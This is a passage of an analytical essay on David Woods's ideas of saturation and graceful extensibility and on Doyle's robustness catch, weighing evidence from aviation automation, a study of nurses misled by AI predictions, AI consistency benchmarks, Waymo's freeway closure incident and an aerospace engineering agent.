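The theory describes a system as a network of units, which may be people, teams or machines. Each has a finite range of responses, its "capacity for maneuver". Ongoing demands use up this capacity, and a unit that has none left is saturated. The risk of saturation depends on how much capacity remains relative to current and upcoming demands. In his 2016 article, Woods redefines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage that risk.

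The people in the numerical example can also saturate, meaning they reach the limit of what they can handle. Suppose they can manage at most 500 rescues per 10,000 cases, more than the usual 360, and a storm pushes half of all cases outside the envelope. The machine fails in 4,005 cases, people rescue 500, and the failure rate rises from 0.5% to about 35%. The earlier record would not have revealed this limit. Surfing Complexity's *my talk from the software should work conference* (2026) connects saturation of this general kind with outage reports from Bluesky, Slack, Cloudflare and Waymo.

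To avoid saturation, a unit has to act before its capacity runs out. In urban firefighting, according to Woods's 2019 slides, a commander who waits to ask for more crews until they are definitely needed has asked too late, so commanders hold some crews in reserve. A unit also needs help from its neighbours, because no unit can have enough capacity alone. An emergency room facing mass casualties takes staff and space from the rest of the hospital. This works only if the other departments see the trouble coming and are willing to disrupt their own work to help, a willingness Woods calls reciprocity.

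Control engineers have made parts of this precise. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) describes a scheme in which the autopilot flies until an anomaly occurs, then hands control to the pilot based on capacity for maneuver. A second scheme also relaxes the commands the aircraft must follow after an anomaly, so that it keeps larger reserves once it recovers. In simulations of this kind of pilot takeover, the aircraft contained the anomaly and continued to follow its commands satisfactorily.

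Holding capacity in reserve leaves less for everyday use. In an example from Bush and colleagues, a communications network that holds back some bandwidth cuts off fewer calls in progress but can serve fewer users. Woods accepts that graceful extensibility trades off with short-term efficiency and advises organisations to balance the two, but he gives no rule for how much to hold back.

A recent attempt to measure graceful extensibility shows how easily it turns back into robustness. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) tested ten methods of controlling a simulated household robot under disturbances of increasing severity, λ, from 0 to 1. At each severity, the researchers compared qualities such as task progress, recovery cost and safety with minimum standards and averaged the worst scores into a margin, M(λ), which is negative when performance is unacceptable. The "stress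 capacity" is the greatest severity at which the margin isn't negative:

λ* = sup{λ ∈ [0, 1] : M(λ) ≥ 0}

Two methods, CoPAL and SMART-LLM, succeeded in almost the same share of tasks, 55.8% and 55.7%, but had stress capacities of 0.85 and 0.40. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. But the researchers chose the disturbances in advance, so the test measures how much of a known kind of stress a robot can handle. Woods's concept also covers disturbances that no one anticipated.

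### Naming the edges in advance

Because his argument relies on unforeseen cases, Woods is open to the charge that nothing could prove him wrong. He could explain any failure by saying the case lay outside the machine's envelope, and any success by saying the case lay inside it or somebody quietly helped. In his 2019 slides, Woods comes closest to replying when he says his theory predicts the effects of proposed changes, including effects that arise when people use new capabilities for their own purposes, but the slides give no numerical prediction that a critic could check.

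Alderson and Doyle's definition of robustness addresses this problem by requiring an engineer to name the system, the property and the disturbances. Developers of autonomous machines already do something similar when they specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they expect a machine to work reliably. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that many deployed systems are reliable only within such limits, and that the limits aren't necessarily shortcomings.

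Woods's argument can be tested once a developer has declared the machine's domain. If the argument is right, the machine should do much worse on cases sampled from outside that domain, and it should fail much more often when people stop intervening. If neither change made much difference, the argument would be wrong about that machine.

Woods would probably object that real boundaries are uncertain and keep moving, so the declared boundaries won't match them. But this mismatch can be tested. If stakeholders easily become overconfident about where the boundaries lie, as Woods says in his 2016 article, machines in real use should fail inside their declared domains more often than their demonstrations suggested.

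## Doyle's catch applied to AI systems

Woods has applied the reasoning behind Doyle's catch to AI several times, although his 2025 slides and articles don't use the name. In *Outmaneuver Complexity*, a podcast episode with Woods as the guest, McGrath and Rivera describe the current boom as a "second AI gold rush" in which people promise seamless automation and overlook the new complexities that come with it. Woods heard much the same promise about expert systems in the 1980s.

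### Wrong, strong and silent automation

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker and Woods take up the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines. Such a machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it can do harm by taking actions that suit a wrong model. Woods had called automation "strong" and "silent" in 1994, and he and Dekker examine what happens when such automation is also wrong.

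Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft had a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In both accidents the sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to understand what was happening. With an accurate sensor, the program would probably have worked well in many demonstration flights.

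The Indonesian case also shows how people can hide a machine's shortfalls. Investigators found that the aircraft had shown the same fault the day before. The crew that day cut the power to the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, and the airline put the aircraft back into service.

MCAS was a simple program, not AI, and its failure was foreseeable because sensors break. Boeing later changed the program to compare readings from two sensors. The accidents are better evidence for Doyle's point about how much work ordinary robustness takes than for Woods's point about surprises nobody could have listed.

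### Woods on AI agents

In the slides for his December 2025 talk, Woods extends the warning to AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of actions on their own. He expects people to delegate more authority to machines as the machines become more capable, which will make the consequences larger when one misbehaves. This is one reason better AI may not end the problem. In a hypothetical case (Woods gives no numbers), a new agent that misbehaved a tenth as often as the old one but did twenty times as much damage each time would double the total damage.

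Woods also worries about how agents will work together, drawing on the re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In these cases, false alerts from one automated system could lead a crew to take the wrong action, and shifts in what each system controlled could go unnoticed. Hidden connections could also make backups fail together, as they did on Ariane 5. Misbehaviour sometimes came during the busiest phases of flight, when the crew had the least time to diagnose it.

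Woods expects similar trouble wherever many people and software agents share work across connected systems. His benchmark is the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025. Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare also broke down within about a month of it. In such failures, a fault in one layer cuts off services for many users who seem unconnected to it.

Woods comes closest to Doyle's catch in the slides when he writes that AI developers "over-estimate algorithm competence" and underestimate the anomalies and surprises of the real world. He thinks the current course leads toward "safety and systems engineering malpractice". The aviation cases and cloud outages don't establish this harsh verdict for AI agents. They show ways that tightly connected automation can fail, but the slides don't count how many agents failed or succeeded. Woods has more direct evidence about AI from an experiment with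 nurses.

### The nursing study

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and Woods published the experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and described it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

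Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked under four conditions:

- with no help from AI
- with a percentage that predicted how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that pointed out relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to the gap between participants' unaided ratings of emergencies and of other cases. If that gap were 4 points, a 100% decline would mean that a misleading prediction moved their rating 4 points in the wrong direction, enough to make an emergency look like a routine case.

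The annotations were supposed to help people judge the prediction for themselves, but they made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo attributes this to the prediction's prominence. It appeared as a solid red bar, which he says "swept everything else away". A less prominent display might have done less harm, so the result may be partly due to this design.

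An average would hide most of this. Suppose every prediction were either very good or very misleading, with effects at the midpoints of the two ranges, a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%. If one prediction in five were misleading, participants would still do about 26% better on average with the tool than without it. The average would turn negative only if more than about 36% of predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average could easily approve a tool that regularly led its nurses to overlook emergencies.

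The experiment measures performance at the extremes because the researchers wanted to know how people respond to good, mediocre and poor predictions. It doesn't show how often a tool would mislead staff on a real ward, which a manager would need to know to decide whether the tool is worth having.

The results also complicate Woods's argument, which depends partly on people making up for machines' failures. Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so they should have been well placed to correct it, but they followed its mistaken predictions instead. Follow-up analyses reported by AI Frontiers suggest that participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and that laziness was not the explanation. The earlier numerical example assumed that people rescued nine in ten of the machine's failures outside its envelope, which would be far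 too optimistic for this tool.

The nursing study, however, strengthens the case for testing people and machines together. Woods had argued in 1985, from mathematical models, that a person paired with a decent monitor could do worse than the monitor alone. In the nursing study, people did worse with a machine than by themselves, which a test of the algorithm alone would have missed.

Most participants were undergraduates, and they judged records on a screen. A nurse on a ward can walk over to the patient or ask a colleague, which might catch some errors. More experience might help too, but the study included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show much about its effect. Morey, Rayo and Woods note that in other studies neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicted who would recover from its mistakes.

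They call their approach Joint Activity Testing and have used it on several other AI tools since 2020. They write that each tool looked impressive in isolation, which put organisations under pressure to deploy it. Every joint test then revealed significant vulnerabilities. This pattern is Doyle's catch, although the article doesn't use the term and gives no figures for the other tools. Joint testing is slow and expensive, and the researchers accept that no test before release can cover everything. They therefore advise organisations to help professionals notice and recover from AI failures rather than rely on patching each failure as it turns up.

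That advice assumes that people have time to step in. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, share Woods's doubts about AI in a crisis. They argue that AI can manage uncertainty that its training data represent, but struggles when failures spread in ways nobody modelled. Yet they would leave some jobs entirely to machines, such as balancing the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow to step in. They want people in command during a crisis, but concede that stress and too much information make human judgement worse. Their paper is an argument about governance and reports no experiment.

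### An exam of easy problems

The researchers behind the remaining evidence don't invoke Woods, so nobody designed it to illustrate his warning. It includes results on both sides.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 problems that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The problems come in families of four, each built around one original problem. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of problems correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a problem.

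Scattered mistakes would account for most of the drop if they were independent. A model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would then get four in a row right about 89% of the time, without any sudden collapse at a boundary. These mistakes still matter to someone who needs the same job done correctly every day.

The comparison between a lenient score and a strict one is closer to Doyle's catch. On the lenient score, which credits a model with a family if it succeeds at least once in four attempts, twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 98.5% and 100%. On the strict score, which requires consistent success, the same models scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. Alderson and Doyle's remark about demonstrating almost anything seems fair here, since showing an audience one success from each family could make the weakest of these models look almost as good as the strongest.

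The exam measures consistency on simple problems. It doesn't measure average performance in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose the original problems partly by how surprising a leading model's failure would be. It also doesn't measure how models handle the unforeseen. It does locate one limit of the models' ability fairly precisely. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A developer who knows this can warn users or work on the weakness, which is harder to do with the surprises that most concern Woods.

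### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo's driverless cars are well past the demonstration stage. In November 2026 they were giving more than half a million rides a week. In comparisons the company has published, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

These results are averages, but they come from real streets and include whatever surprises the cars met there. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy works only under idealised conditions. Waymo has now driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of injury crashes. A fleet has to drive much further to show a reliable difference in deaths, because US roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

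The record also reflects human help. Waymo's cars can send remote staff requests for guidance in confusing situations, and the crash rate doesn't show how often the staff helped a car avoid a crash. This would matter to a manager who wanted to run the cars without the staff, but not to a passenger, since the staff come with the service.

In November, several Waymo cars mishandled an edge case when they drove into a freeway construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred the cars from its freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but city service continued. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries.

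Nobody was hurt, so the incident would not change the injury-crash figures. By Alderson and Doyle's definition, the two results concern different properties. Waymo's cars are more robust than human drivers at avoiding injury crashes, but they were fragile at obeying a closure, which would have been hard to predict from their good injury record. Construction is an ordinary part of freeway driving, so the cars seem to have failed in conditions Waymo had chosen for them. We would expect failures of this kind from Woods's argument, though one incident can't show that they happen more often than Waymo's testing suggested.

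Several cars made the same mistake, and an average safety record can hide failures that happen together. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman considers a city where all the traffic lights go out. If 98% of a fleet of 1,000 cars handled it properly, 20 would still be in trouble at once. Human drivers react differently from one another, so their mistakes are partly independent, but cars that run the same software can all fail together. A fleet could therefore have a far better yearly record than human drivers and still do worse on the day of an earthquake. Koopman's 98% is hypothetical, and the crash record neither confirms nor rules out that possibility.

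Waymo's decision to stop freeway rides was a sensible response to the limits of what its cars could handle. The company withdrew to conditions that the cars managed well and kept most of the service going. People made that decision, under some pressure from a regulator, so Woods would probably say that the organisation adapted rather than the cars.

### An AI agent that copes with change

In *DUCTILE*, Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) describe a case in which conventional software is brittle and an AI agent copes. They worked with GKN Aerospace's engines division, a Swedish manufacturer of jet-engine components. Its engineers analyse the strength of parts with chains of scripts and specialist programs, which can fail when a customer sends data in a new format. Companies often respond by adding rules for more situations, which makes the software more complex and creates new ways for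 it to fail. This is a small version of Alderson and Doyle's complexity spiral.

DUCTILE's agent reads the company's documented procedure, inspects the data and writes code to process them. It then runs the same verified engineering tools a person would use. The agent adapts the steps, but the tools do the engineering calculations in a fixed way. An engineer reviews the plan, supervises the work and makes the final judgement.

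The researchers tried the agent on a real type of task, preparing load data for a structural analysis. The input differed from what the procedure expected in format, units, naming and method, and any one of these differences would have broken a traditional script. The agent produced correct results that followed the company's method in all ten repeated runs. Two practising engineers also used the agent, and they supervised it in different ways.

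This counts against the assumption that adding AI always makes a system more brittle. The changes were outside the old software's competence envelope, and the agent handled them without anyone writing a new rule for each. Woods's critics could reasonably take this as an early sign that language models supply some of the flexibility he has found missing in machines since the 1980s.

The study by Pradas-Gómez and colleagues is still a demonstration, with one task and changes that the researchers selected. Ten successes in a row are also weak evidence of high reliability, since a process that failed a quarter of the time would produce such a run about once in 18 attempts. The researchers list robustness to "foreseeable variation" among their requirements, and the four changes they tested were foreseeable. The study therefore measures performance at the limits of the old software and provides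 much less evidence about the agent's own limits.

The researchers also report that handing over the mundane steps can leave engineers with an exhausting job of supervision, the sort of change in work that the substitution myth leaves out. The nursing study is a reason for concern, because supervision protects against errors only if the supervisor can recognise them. If the agent converted a unit wrongly and a tired engineer missed it, the verified tool would correctly calculate the part's strength, but for the wrong load.
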